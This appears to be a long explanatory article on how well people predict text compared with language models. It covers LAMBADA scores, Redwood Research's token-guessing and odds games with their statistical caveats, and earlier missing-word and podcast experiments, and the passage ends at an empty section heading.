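The gap between the reader and the LSTM is 14 percentage points on ordinary passages and 86 on LAMBADA. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that standard models were bound to fail the test by design.

The design suited its purpose, and the results show that people could use the wider story in some passages where the models of 2016 could not. But the passages were kept because people succeeded on them, so the results don't measure how often people succeed on ordinary text.

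The control set is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that people were still better than models in 2016 at guessing the last word of a sentence in a novel. The evidence is thin because it comes from one person and 100 passages. The reader's score of 36% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the reader was ahead of the LSTM, but by an uncertain amount.

The last row of the table shows that selection can also change the ranking of models. Chu and colleagues' system could only choose a word that had already appeared in the passage. More than 80% of LAMBADA's answers appear earlier in the passage, because a repeated name or object helps people guess the word. In the passages that Paperno and colleagues gave to their first readers, under 15% did. The system did far better than the LSTM on LAMBADA but less than half as well as the LSTM on unfiltered text.

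### OpenAI's human perplexity of 1 to 2

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included a table comparing the model with people. On LAMBADA, it listed a human accuracy of "95%+" against 63.24% for GPT-2, and a human perplexity of "~1–2" against 8.6. It did not cite a source for either human figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues think the human perplexity was probably an educated guess based on how LAMBADA was made. The table listed human performance as "unknown" on the Penn Treebank and several other collections of ordinary text.

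The guess is plausible for this test. Suppose a reader is right 86% of the time, like Chu's, and gives the true word a probability of 0.95 in those cases and 0.01 in the others. The perplexity is almost exactly 2. If the reader gives the missed words a probability of only 0.001, it rises to 2.7. A perplexity between 1 and 2 therefore requires either higher accuracy or reasonable probabilities for the words the reader misses. OpenAI reported no measurement of the probabilities people assign.

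However, a low human perplexity on LAMBADA is very weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA and 35.76 on the Penn Treebank, so it predicted LAMBADA's last words much better than the average word of news, even though the human filtering gave it no advantage.

In the LessWrong thread, one contributor assumed that people had about half of GPT-3's loss and estimated that a model would need 2.2 million times as much computing power as GPT-3 to match them. The contributor forecast that this would happen in 2027 by extrapolating the growth of the largest projects, or in 2038 by extrapolating the fall in costs. Another contributor thought GPT-3 was probably already much better than people at predicting text. The two could disagree so widely because nobody had a usable measurement of how well people predict ordinary text.

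### Model scores on LAMBADA since 2016

| Year of result | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best language model in the original paper | 0.1% |
| 2016 | Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% |
| 2017 | Chu and colleagues' best system | 49.0% |
| 2018 | Universal Transformer | 56.25% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 63.24% |
| 2022 | MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 87.15% |
| 2023 | PaLM 2-L (Google) | 86.9% |
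| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 73.2% |

The Universal Transformer's score appears in *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019), which still described GPT-2 as far from the human performance of 86%. In June 2026, Wizwand, a website that collects published results, listed the MT-NLG and PaLM 2-L scores as the highest on its *word prediction* page. The Llama 3.1 score, from Wizwand's *Question Answering on LAMBADA*, dates from April 2026. It belongs to a small model tuned to follow instructions, so it does not mean that models have become worse.

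The table omits GPT-3, whose perplexity fell from 3.0 to 1.92 when its prompt included a few worked examples. With the lower score, GPT-3 was already within OpenAI's range for people in 2020.

Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. *Universal Transformers* (2018) distinguishes between predicting the word from a full vocabulary, as a language model does, and treating the passage as a reading-comprehension question. Scores also depend on whether the model must predict a whole word or a single token. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports more than 80% for an experimental model that had to supply only the last token of the passage. If the final word has several tokens, the model sees all but the last of them, so the paper warns against comparing this figure with scores for whole words.

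The best models have matched Chu's reader, but that does not show that they predict text better than people. The reader's 86% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and OpenAI's 95% or the 100% that the selection process guarantees could equally well serve as the human score. Running recent models on the unfiltered control set would be a better test. Wizwand's best score there is still 36%, the same as Chu's reader scored in 2017. On unselected web text, where Shlegeris and colleagues tested people and models directly, people did worse than even small models.

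## People against models at guessing the single next token

The Redwood researchers built a website where people could predict text one token at a time, as language models do. Shlegeris, Roger and Chan described the results in a 2022 LessWrong forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. A journal published a revised version in 2024, with McLean as a fourth author and extra checks suggested by reviewers. People did worse than small models in both versions, but the checks made it less clear why, and how small a model could be and still beat them.

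### How the game worked

The text came from the validation set of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Developers keep a validation set out of training so that they can test on it. Players read the start of a passage and entered the token they thought most likely to come next. The website then showed the true token and added it to the text, and the player guessed again. The website accepted only tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but players had to work out where the tokenizer would split a word.

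Sixty people made 18,530 guesses. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood, and the rest came from a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. The pay was $30 an hour, so careless guesses earned as much as careful ones. The researchers did not think this mattered much, because some of the scores came from Redwood staff and advisers they believed were trying hard.

Players could not enter a line break or a fragment of an unusual character. These were the correct answers to 6.3% of the questions, and the researchers left those questions out. The exclusion makes little difference to the players' accuracy, which was 29%. It would have been about 33% if they had got all of the excluded questions right, and about 27% if they had got them all wrong.

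### The scores

Sixty players guessed the right token 29% of the time, and the 38 who gave at least 50 answers were right 30% of the time. Shlegeris and colleagues report that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even the smallest model they tested, GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every player.

| | 2022 post | 2024 paper |
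|---|---|---|
| All players | 29% | 29% |
| Players with at least 50 answers | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 56% |
| Smallest model | fairseq-125M, above all players but one | GPT-Neo-125M, above all players |

Neither version explains why their accuracy figures for GPT-3 differ. GPT-3 is ahead of people with either figure, by 20 percentage points with the lower one and 27 with the higher. The players made more than 18,000 guesses, so chance could have moved their average by about one point, or a little more because guesses on the same passage are not independent.

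The player who beat fairseq-125M, a model the same size as the smallest GPT-Neo, guessed only 70 tokens. With so few guesses, luck alone can easily put a score ten percentage points above or below a player's long-run accuracy, so one such result among sixty players is weak evidence that anyone could beat the model regularly.

An accuracy of 29% is in line with other results, though it may look low for fluent readers. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Owens and colleagues in which eight people guessed missing words correctly 26% of the time, even though they could also see the words after the gap. Chu and colleagues tested a single reader on unfiltered passages from novels. That reader got 36%, with several sentences of context and only whole words to guess.

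Top-1 accuracy gives people no credit for near misses. One commenter on the 2022 post, who played for about twenty minutes and got roughly 20%, reported guessing "deserved" where the text had "earned", "drive" where it had "dedication", and "Vice" where it had "President".

Models get no credit for near misses either, so strict scoring alone cannot explain the gap. But the examples show that much of the task is choosing between wordings that mean nearly the same thing. Another commenter imagined a news report on a drug, which might say that the developer is planning phase 2 trials or that phase 2 trials are the next step. A reader can know exactly what the sentence will convey and still have only a vague idea of which wording the journalist chose. A model trained on a huge amount of text has much better estimates of how often writers use each one. Predicting web pages also requires broad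 factual knowledge, which Shlegeris and colleagues suggest may take more memory than people have.

### Whole words and pieces of words

The players' unfamiliarity with tokens is a more serious problem for the comparison. A player who is certain that a sentence begins with "Anyhow" still has to know to enter only "Any". One commenter reported making many mistakes with spaces and punctuation, and pointed out that nobody learns to read in tokens.

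To see how much this mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues recalculated the scores using only tokens that were whole words. They kept a token if it began with a space, otherwise contained only letters, and came before another token that began with a space. This rule keeps "_we" and "_left" in "Anyhow, we left early." It drops both parts of "Anyhow", the punctuation, and "_early", because a full stop follows "_early". In the game's text, 62% of the tokens passed.

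The gap between people and models was considerably smaller on these tokens. These tokens made up 62% of the total, and players were right 29% of the time overall, so they guessed at most about 47% of these tokens correctly. The figure is lower if they got any commas, full stops or word endings right.

Shlegeris and colleagues do not claim the obvious explanation, that people had trouble with tokens and not with English, because the filter may have helped people in other ways. It selects positions by the correct answer, which neither the players nor the models knew when they guessed, and this can favour a worse predictor. Suppose that after "She closed the door", the text continues with a comma 50% of the time, with "_and" 30% of the time, and with some other word 20% of the time. A predictor who makes the best guess, the comma, is right 50% of the time, while one who thinks only in words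 and guesses "and" is right 30% of the time. If the filter removes all the cases in which the answer was a comma, the first predictor's accuracy drops to zero and the second one's rises to 60%.

If people tend to guess whole words, as the researchers suspect, some of the improvement comes from this effect. The filter also tends to remove rare names, because tokenizers usually split them into pieces. Models are far better than most people at judging how common such names are, which helps them predict text, so a comparison that leaves out these names understates their advantage.

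A commenter proposed a cleaner test, in which people guess whole words and the experimenter converts the model's token probabilities into word probabilities. For a word made of two tokens, the experimenter multiplies the two tokens' probabilities.

The model's most likely word may not start with its most likely token. Suppose it gives the piece "_un" a probability of 0.35 and the word "_the" a probability of 0.3. If "_un" is equally likely to continue as "unhappy", "unlikely" or "unfair", each of those words has a probability of about 0.12, so the best whole-word guess is "the". (A full calculation would also include the probability that the word ends there.) A model's accuracy on words can therefore differ from its accuracy on tokens, and the filtered scores do not measure accuracy on words.

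Letters avoid the difficulty because everyone who can read knows them. In the Ukrainian experiment people guessed letters, and the larger models probably still beat even the best third of the sessions. So tokenization is probably not the only reason people lose to large models. For the smallest models, the question is much more open.

### Overlap with the models' training data

The other check concerned memorisation. GPT-Neo and the related model GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text that may contain some of the web pages used in the game. If it does, part of their lead could come from memorisation.

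Shlegeris and colleagues used the Pile to test whether models rely on memorised passages. They took the first 256 tokens of 1,024 random passages and compared text from the training set with text that the developers had held out. A model that relied heavily on memorisation should do much better on the training text.

| Model | Accuracy on training text | Accuracy on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.1% | 48.3% |
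| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 57.9% | 58.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. All three models were slightly more accurate on the text they had not seen.

The models' perplexity, however, was better on the training text than on held-out text: 22.8 against 29.3 for GPT-Neo-125M, and 9.6 against 12.5 for GPT-J. These differences are weak evidence of memorisation because the margins of error on the held-out figures are very wide (11.2 and 4.4). In log loss, the advantage on training text was 0.36 bits for the smallest model, 0.47 for the middle one and 0.38 for the largest. Larger models usually memorise more, so if memorisation were the cause, the advantage should increase steadily with size. It seems more likely that the held-out sample happened to contain a few very hard passages, which can raise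 the average loss a lot while barely changing accuracy.

The check did not include GPT-3 and used average passages, so it can't rule out that a model remembered a particular page that many other sites had copied. But memorisation would explain the result of the game only if it accounted for GPT-Neo-125M's lead over every player, and the effect of memorisation on that model's accuracy was too small to detect.

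### Roger's revision of the claim

After the journal accepted the paper, Fabien Roger, who had run much of the analysis, wrote in the comments on the LessWrong post that a big reason people did poorly was that they were bad at tokenization. He thought that overlap with the training data probably had only a small effect, and that overall the original results were "slightly overstated".

He singled out GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. Judging from the context, he probably meant that he no longer considered it clearly better than people, but his sentence has one negative too many and, read literally, means that he now considered it clearly worse. He remained confident that people lose badly to the smallest base models in practical use for generating text, such as StableLM-1.6B, which is more than ten times the size of GPT-2-small. He also described the study as a three-week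 project from when he was a very inexperienced researcher, and credited peer review with catching honest mistakes.

The summary changed in the same direction between the two versions. The post named fairseq-125M as a model that people consistently fail to match, and compared it to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model. In the journal abstract, Shlegeris and colleagues instead name GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is about ten times as large as fairseq-125M.

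The rest of the paper does not fully reflect this change. Its discussion still describes people as worse than models the size of GPT-2-small, "even on the top-1 prediction task", although the closest model in the top-1 game was GPT-Neo-125M, not GPT-2-small itself. A few lines later, the researchers allow that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2-small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B. In 2022 they had conceded this only for models of about GPT-1's size, such as fairseq-125M.

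The abstract is the better guide. GPT-Neo-125M did beat all sixty players at guessing GPT-2's tokens. Whether such a small model would also beat people at guessing whole words is uncertain, because the whole-word scores were much closer and nobody knows how much of that was due to the filter. GPT-3's lead was much larger, so it is more likely to hold after such corrections. All of these models date from 2020 and 2021.

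### How much practice would help

The first commenter on the post raised a different objection. When people call the Go program AlphaGo superhuman, they are comparing it with professionals who trained for years and were the best among a large population of players. The people in the token game were beginners by that standard, since they had at most a few hours of practice and nobody had selected them for talent.

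Another commenter replied that it would be interesting to see how good people could become if guessing the next token were a competitive sport. The commenter guessed that the best humans would still be worse than GPT-3, but left open whether they would be worse than GPT-2.

Comparing the players to beginners at Go slightly overstates their inexperience. A Go beginner knows nothing about which moves are good, but every player of the token game had been reading for most of their life. They lacked experience in turning that knowledge into a single best guess, in units they had never seen before. Practice could make the units familiar fairly quickly. It could also improve strategy, and the commenter who had the near misses thought there was obvious room for this. The same commenter found guessing easier further into a text, once it was clear who was writing and why.

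The game offers some evidence on practice. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took them roughly five hours. Their accuracies were 26%, 26%, 27%, 28%, 31%, 31% and 32%, for an average of 29%, the same as for all players. The differences between the seven are not much larger than chance would produce if they were all equally good. (The paper's discussion mentions only one to two hours of practice, without explaining the difference.)

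These figures average all of a player's guesses, so they could hide some learning. A player who improved from 25% in the first half to 33% in the second would also average 29%. Players who kept going may also have differed from those who stopped early. Measuring learning would require comparing the same players' early and late guesses.

A commenter suggested doing this over several days, calculating the gain from each doubling of practice time, and extrapolating. The result would depend heavily on the rate of improvement. Suppose a player scores 29% after five hours and gains two percentage points with every doubling. Reaching 48%, the accuracy of GPT-Neo-125M on the Pile, would take nine and a half doublings, or about 3,600 hours. That is around two years of full-time work, which is not unusual for a serious competitor in chess or Go. Reaching GPT-3's 56% would take thirteen and a half doublings,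 or about 58,000 hours, which is nearly thirty years of full-time work. At four points per doubling, reaching 56% would take about 540 hours.

Such fast learning would probably have shown up in the game. If each doubling of practice added four points, a player with 500 guesses should average about nine points higher than a player with 100. At two points per doubling, the difference should be almost five points. But the seven most practised players were no better than the rest, so even two points per doubling looks optimistic unless they started out unusually weak. Text is also partly unpredictable, which limits how accurate any predictor can become, though that limit is unknown.

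How much the lack of practice matters depends on the question being asked. One participant in the discussion argued that the contest did not need to be fair, since nobody objects that a calculator gets its numbers typed in while a person has to read them. The game is good evidence of how well ordinary readers can guess tokens when asked. It is weaker evidence of how well a trained specialist could do, and it does not test whether people predict words better while reading than they can report in a game.

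## Estimating human perplexity from comparisons of two tokens

The Redwood researchers could not estimate human perplexity from the top-1 game, so they built a second game in which players gave odds. The estimated human perplexity was higher than that of every model in the comparison. But the estimate also depends on how well people handle odds, and the game can't separate this skill from their knowledge of English.

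### How the second game worked

A player saw the start of a web page, at most 120 tokens long, and two candidates for the next token. One was the real next token, and the website had sampled the other from GPT-2-small's predicted probabilities. In the example on the training screen, a newspaper article breaks off after "The marketing director for the", and the candidates are "Prairie" and "Hay". The player then estimated the probability that the first candidate was the real one, choosing 1%, 99%, or any multiple of 10% in between.

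Shlegeris and colleagues recruited 54 people, again from Redwood's staff and the Bountied Rationality group, and paid them $15 for a set of questions. Nineteen people finished a set of 40 questions, each from a different text, and eleven finished a set of 80 questions from eight texts. This gave 1,640 comparisons (19 × 40 + 11 × 80) across 120 prompts, with either 11 or 19 answers per prompt. Different people could see the same true token paired with different alternatives.

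### From ratios to a probability

An answer of 80% means that the player considers the first token four times as likely as the second. Call the true token y, and let h(x) be the probability that a player would give to any token x. Each comparison then provides a ratio:

r(x) = h(x) ÷ h(y)

A player's probabilities for all tokens add up to 1, so the ratios for all tokens, including y itself, add up to 1 ÷ h(y). Turned around, this gives

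h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ r(x)

So the researchers can work out the probability of the true token without asking for it directly, which would reveal the answer. But the full sum has about 50,000 terms, and each would take one comparison.

Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, which makes a shortcut possible. Importance sampling estimates a sum from a random sample that favours the terms expected to be large, and corrects for having favoured them. Here GPT-2-small chooses the sample. If g(x) is the probability that the model gives to token x, dividing each ratio by g(x) makes up for how often the model produces that token:

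h(y) ≈ 1 ÷ [(1/n) × Σ r(x) ÷ g(x)]

The sum now runs over only the n tokens that the website drew. Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens and that A is the true one:

| Token | Player's probability | Ratio to A | Generator's probability | Weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

In four typical draws, the generator produces A once, B twice and C once. The mean of the weighted ratios is (4 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.6) ÷ 4 = 2, so the estimate of h(A) is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, which is correct. When the generator draws A, the two candidates are the same token, so the website skips the question and records a ratio of 1.

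To get from single prompts to a log loss, Shlegeris and colleagues calculated how far the human loss lies above that of GPT-2-small, and then added the model's own loss, which they knew:

human loss − model loss ≈ average over prompts of log₂ [(1/n) × Σ r(x) × g(y) ÷ g(x)]

If a player's probabilities were identical to the model's, every term in the inner sum would be 1 and the difference would be zero, whichever tokens came up. The factor g(y) does not change the estimate for a single prompt, because it cancels in the conversion back to h(y), but it makes the average over prompts less noisy. A token that surprises a person usually surprises a model too, so the difference between their losses varies less from prompt to prompt than either loss does.

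### A score that rewards honest odds

The rival tokens came from a language model, which creates a problem. Suppose a player thinks A has a probability of 0.4 and B has a probability of 0.1, and that GPT-2-small would assign the same probabilities. The player sees both tokens and has to bet on which is real. Either the text continued with A and the model produced B, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1, or the text continued with B and the model produced A, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4. These are equal, so the best bet is 50%, even though the player considers A four times as likely to come next. A player who thought the model wrote exactly like people would always answer 50%, and the researchers would learn nothing from the answers.

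They solved this with a scoring rule that makes 80% the best answer in such a case. If p is the player's stated probability for A, the score is

g(A) × log p if A is the real token

g(B) × log(1 − p) if B is the real token

The player expects the first case with a probability proportional to h(A) × g(B) and the second with one proportional to h(B) × g(A). The expected score is therefore proportional to

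g(A) × g(B) × [h(A) × log p + h(B) × log(1 − p)]

The model's probabilities now appear only as a common factor, which has no effect on the best choice of p. The expression is at its maximum where h(A) ÷ p = h(B) ÷ (1 − p), and so

p = h(A) ÷ [h(A) + h(B)]

With 0.4 and 0.1, this is 80%. The result holds whatever the player believes about GPT-2-small.

In the game, the researchers multiplied the scores by 1,000 and shifted them so that an answer of 50% always scored zero. In the instructions, they also gave players a simpler way to think about the task, by imagining that the website had picked the wrong token uniformly at random from the vocabulary. This assumption leads to the same best answer.

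A rule like this works only if players understand it, and Shlegeris and colleagues call the assumption of optimal play questionable. Some players told them that the scoring was hard to follow. In the comments on *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, one player who had given the right token 99% and received only two points said the token had been obvious to the model too. But under the published formula, assuming natural logarithms, that score means GPT-2-small had given the token a probability of only about 0.003. Another player lost 400 points on an answer of 30%, which under the same formula means the model had given the true token a probability of nearly 0.8.

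### What the players scored

Shlegeris and colleagues published the perplexities as a chart, and their text helps narrow down the values. They describe their human estimate as inconsistent with Shannon's range, which they convert to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, and the explanations they give are mostly reasons it might be too high. The human estimate is therefore above 60, a log loss of more than 5.9 bits. They also say the gap between people and models is much larger than half a bit. The models' perplexities were close to those of the GPT-Neo models on held-out text, where the smallest model had a perplexity of 29.3.

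The researchers estimated the models' perplexities from the same prompts, using the models' own ratios in place of the players'. The method gives the exact perplexity only for GPT-2-small, because that model generated the rival tokens.

The claim became weaker between the two versions of the study. In 2022, the researchers concluded that people were worse than even a toy model with two layers (a neural network's processing stages) at giving calibrated odds between tokens. In the journal version, they concluded that people were worse than GPT-2-small, which has twelve layers. That is much less striking, because GPT-2-small is a better predictor. The two-layer model's true loss was 1.3 bits higher, so its perplexity was about two and a half times as high.

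The error bars in the chart extend two standard errors either way, calculated from the variation in loss across the 120 prompts. For example, if the loss at single positions has a standard deviation of 3.5 bits, the bar runs from about 0.64 to 1.56 times the estimated perplexity. The bars may be somewhat too narrow, because 80 of the prompts came from eight texts, and an unusual text affects all ten of its prompts. But people and models faced the same prompts, so the difference between them is more certain than it appears from the separate bars.

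The researchers warn in the 2022 post that the bars show only where the estimate would probably land if they repeated the experiment with new samples. They expected the true human loss to be above the top of the bar.

The researchers checked the result in two more ways. First, they recalculated the perplexities 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the players. Human perplexity stayed above the models', so a few careless players can't explain the result. Second, they limited the analysis to the 84 prompts whose true token was a space followed only by letters. The conclusions still held, whereas a similar filter had considerably narrowed the gap in the top-1 game. That difference makes sense, because players comparing two tokens did not have to work out where a token would end. However, the filter was also looser this time, since it let through the first piece of a long word and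 did not restrict the rival token.

### Too few draws make people look better

The estimate of a player's loss is the logarithm of an average, so with a small sample it is too low on average. In the three-token case, the player's true loss is 1 bit. If the website draws only one token, it draws A a quarter of the time, with a weighted ratio of 4 and an estimated loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It draws B half of the time, with an estimated loss of 0.26 bits, and C a quarter of the time, with an estimated loss of 0.68 bits. The average of these estimates is 0.80 bits. With two draws the average is 0.88 bits, and it approaches 1 bit as the number of draws grows.

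The error is worse if people expect words that GPT-2-small rarely produces. Suppose a player gives a token z a probability of 0.5 and the true token 0.1, but the model gives z only 0.02. Ten draws from the model will not include z 82% of the time. The analysis then leaves out half of the player's probability, estimates the true token's probability at about 0.2 instead of 0.1, and makes the loss about one bit too low. When z is drawn, its weighted ratio is 250 and the estimated loss is too high, but this happens too rarely to offset the underestimates.

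To measure the error, Shlegeris and colleagues tried the method on models whose true loss they could calculate. With about 40 draws per prompt, the estimate was at most half a bit too low, even for the two-layer model. The players gave only 11 or 19 answers per prompt, so the error for people could easily be larger. Leaving out half of the players also lowered the estimates for both people and models, as expected with a smaller sample.

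The main comparison still holds despite this weakness. GPT-2-small has no such error, so correcting for it would put people even further behind that model.

### Poor odds make people look worse

The other errors mostly overstate human perplexity, and the simplest is noise. Suppose a player considers two tokens equally likely but answers 80% half of the time and 20% the other half. The answers are right on average, but the ratios are 4 and 1/4, and their mean is 2.1 instead of 1. If this happened with every rival token, it would add about one bit to the estimated loss.

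Cautious answers raise the estimated perplexity even more. A player who always answers 50% in effect rates all tokens as equally likely, which with enough draws would give a perplexity of 50,000. Someone who finds it hard to choose between two rare tokens may well answer 50%, even though no reader of English believes that "Prairie" and every other token are equally likely after "The marketing director for the".

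The coarse choice of answers also limits how confident a player can be. Suppose somebody is 99% sure of the true token and gives each of a hundred others a probability of 0.0001. The true token is then 9,900 times as likely as any one rival, but the most confident answer on the screen is 99%, which means only 99 times as likely. With enough draws to estimate the full sum, the answers would have these effects:

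| Answer for the true token against each rival | Estimated probability of the true token | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact odds (not available) | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1.0 bits |
| 90% | 0.08 | 3.6 bits |

A player who is almost certain, and right, thus appears to do no better than chance. One who chooses 90% instead of 99% appears to have been badly surprised. The sample would contain few of these unlikely alternative tokens, but each has a large weight because GPT-2-small rarely produces it.

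The limit sometimes makes people look better at prediction than they are. If a player thinks the real token is 5,000 times less likely than the other token, the most extreme answer available records a factor of only 99, so the estimate understates the player's surprise.

For a fairer comparison, Shlegeris and colleagues also rounded the models' probabilities to the nearest of the 11 answers. They then rounded both these and the players' recorded answers more heavily, first to five values (10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%) and then to three (20%, 50% and 80%). The models' perplexity rose significantly, while the human figure rose only a little. So the heavier rounding removed useful information from the models' probabilities, but it seems to have removed much less from the players' answers. Fabien Roger, who designed the experiment, later said that people's difficulty with fine-grained probabilities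 was a possible reason for the very poor human perplexity.

One commenter who played the game reported the same problem. They said the difficulty was mostly in deciding how confident to be, rather than which token was likelier, and that they lost the most to the models by confusing 99% with 90%. They suggested replacing the extreme answers with 5% and 95%, which would penalize mistakes less but make the perplexity estimate worse. In the example above, an answer of 95% gives the true token an estimated probability of only 0.16. The commenter also suggested having people pick the best two tokens out of five, which would avoid probabilities but would no longer measure perplexity.

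### When players disagree

To combine answers from different people, the researchers assume that all players have exactly the same probabilities for a given prompt, which the 2022 post calls a "dubious assumption". Without it, they would have had only one answer per person for each prompt, far too few to estimate anyone's loss.

The assumption is certainly false, and the method can overestimate the players' average loss as a result. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that one player gives the true token a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which average 1.74. The method averages the sums of their ratios, which are 1.11 and 10, and gets 5.56. It therefore estimates the probability of the true token as 1/5.56, or 0.18, which gives a loss of 2.47 bits.

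The same happens with any number of tokens. The sum of a player's ratios is 1 divided by that player's probability for the true token, so with enough answers the method averages these inverses. One player who considers the true token nearly impossible can outweigh several who expected it. If the researchers had averaged the probabilities instead, as Cover and King did with bets, the result in the example would have been 0.5 and the loss only 1 bit.

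Disagreement among subjects therefore adds an unknown amount to the estimated human loss. The amount may be large, because individual subjects differed widely in the betting experiment. The models don't have this problem, because each model's ratios all come from one set of probabilities.

### What the ranking means

Taken at face value, the odds that people gave between pairs of tokens fit web text worse than GPT-2-small's probabilities do, even though the error from having few draws favours people.

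Noise, caution and disagreement can each add one bit or more to the human loss, and the study does not estimate their combined size. The results therefore don't show that people know less than GPT-2-small about which words are likely to come next. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that the high perplexity is probably due in part to poor calibration, and conclude only that the results are reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high.

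Players who posted their scores in the comments had mixed results. The player who had trouble with 99% and 90% scored 747 on the set of 40 questions. On the same set, the two-layer model scored −55, the 12-layer model 755, and the 24-layer model 866. Another player scored 175, while the two-layer model scored 921. The two-layer model's scores varied so much between these sessions that a single session is a poor guide to skill, and people who post their results are not a random sample. Still, the first player's result suggests that somebody careful with odds might come close to GPT-2-small.

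A better experiment could separate people's knowledge of likely words from their skill at stating odds. It could train players in probability first, or use half of the answers to learn how to correct players' stated odds and then score the other half. If the corrected human loss fell close to GPT-2-small's, poor calibration would explain most of the gap. For now, the top-1 game is better evidence of people's knowledge of likely words because it doesn't require them to state odds.

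### The disagreement with Shannon

If people had a perplexity between 7 and 60, the estimate from the token game would be too high. Shlegeris and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Their players were poorly calibrated and had to round their answers, which may have raised the estimate. Shannon's subjects, whom the post identifies as his wife Mary and his colleague Oliver, may have been better at the task or had more practice. The texts also differed.

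The first reason is probably the most important, because Shannon's guess counts ignore confidence, while the token game penalises every error in confidence. The choice of text could also matter a lot. According to Teahan and Cleary's compression results, switching from the Jefferson biography Shannon used to a Hardy novel alone roughly doubles the perplexity per token. Lack of context is an unlikely explanation, because a 120-token prompt has about 540 characters, while Shannon's subject had 100.

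In the comments, the researchers defended using Shannon's figures as an estimate of human performance, although he was trying to measure the entropy of English. A commenter pointed out that Cover and King's betting experiment had given a higher figure than Shannon's, which was consistent with the results of the token game. The researchers added a note about this to the post.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems. The researchers noted in their reply that poorly calibrated people also do badly in the betting experiment, so both methods can overestimate human perplexity for the same reason.

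## Guessing the words of a spoken story and of repeated text

People guessing the next whole word don't need to know where a tokenizer would cut it or to state odds, which were both problems in the Redwood games. No filter for single-word tokens is needed either. People come closer to the models in these experiments than they did when guessing tokens. The models still lead, partly because they recall earlier text exactly.

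### Missing words in the 1990s

*A Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance using Missing-Word Tests* (Owens, OʼBoyle and colleagues, 1997) compared eight people with an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. The people guessed the missing word correctly 26% of the time. The model did almost as well, although on average it could use at most half of the context. People were better than the model at content words, such as nouns and verbs.

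Owens, Krüger and colleagues ran a larger test two years later, reported in *A Missing-Word Test Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance* (1999). They asked 48 people to guess words missing from newspaper extracts and enquiries about train timetables. Participants started with two words of context and got more after each wrong guess. By the end, they had found 49% of the missing newspaper words when they could see text on both sides of the gap, compared with 25% when they could see only the text before it.

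With only the text before the gap, the task is the same as next-word prediction. These are the scores for the newspaper extracts:

| Context before the missing word | People | N-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 5% | 16% |
| 4 words | 13% | 17% |
| 6 words | 16.5% | 17% |
| 8 words | 19% | 17% |
| The sentence so far | 22.5% | 17% |
| The sentence so far and the one before | 25% | 17% |

The model was more accurate than people when there was very little context, but people overtook it at about six words because it could not use anything further back. The bottom rows somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because their scores include every word they had guessed correctly up to that point, and by the last row they had had up to six attempts.

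### Guessing every word of a podcast

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-2 with people at guessing the next word in the transcript of a 30-minute episode of the podcast *This American Life*. They divided the story's 5,113 words into six parts and recruited 50 people for each. Participants saw the last ten words, typed a guess for the next word, saw the true word and then guessed the one after it. Those who started later in the story listened to the earlier parts first. GPT-2 can use about a thousand tokens of earlier text.

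For each word, the researchers calculated the share of the 50 participants who guessed it. The average was 28%. Someone who always guessed "the" would have been right 6% of the time.

Shlegeris and colleagues describe the 28% as the accuracy of an "ensemble" of 50 people and compare it with 36% for GPT-2. But it is the average accuracy of individual participants, not the accuracy of the group's most common answer. The group's accuracy can be worked out from another result in the paper, which compares that answer with GPT-2's best guess:

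| | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group's most common answer right | 27.6% | 9.2% |
| Group's most common answer wrong | 8.4% | 54.7% |

The group was therefore right for about 37% of the words (27.6 + 9.2), roughly level with GPT-2 at 36% (27.6 + 8.4). A typical participant was eight percentage points behind GPT-2.

A group's most common answer can be right much more often than its average member because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose 40% of participants guess the first of two words correctly and the rest all give different answers. For the second word, 10% are right, but 30% agree on a wrong answer. The participants' average accuracy is 25%, while the most common answer is right for one of the two words, or 50%. In the podcast experiment, when more than 40% of participants agreed on a word, that word was right more than 95% of the time.

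Voting also reduces the effect of careless guesses. Each participant had to guess about 850 words for a fixed $10, and a few bored people would lower the average without changing the most common answer. The 28% average may therefore understate how well an attentive reader can guess, while the 37% from voting overstates how well most individual readers can, even attentive ones.

Words that more participants guessed correctly also tended to get higher probabilities from GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none). The participants' most common answer matched GPT-2's top prediction at 49.1% of positions. Both were correct at 27.6% of positions, so both gave the same wrong word at 21.5%.

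### Content words in a story told aloud

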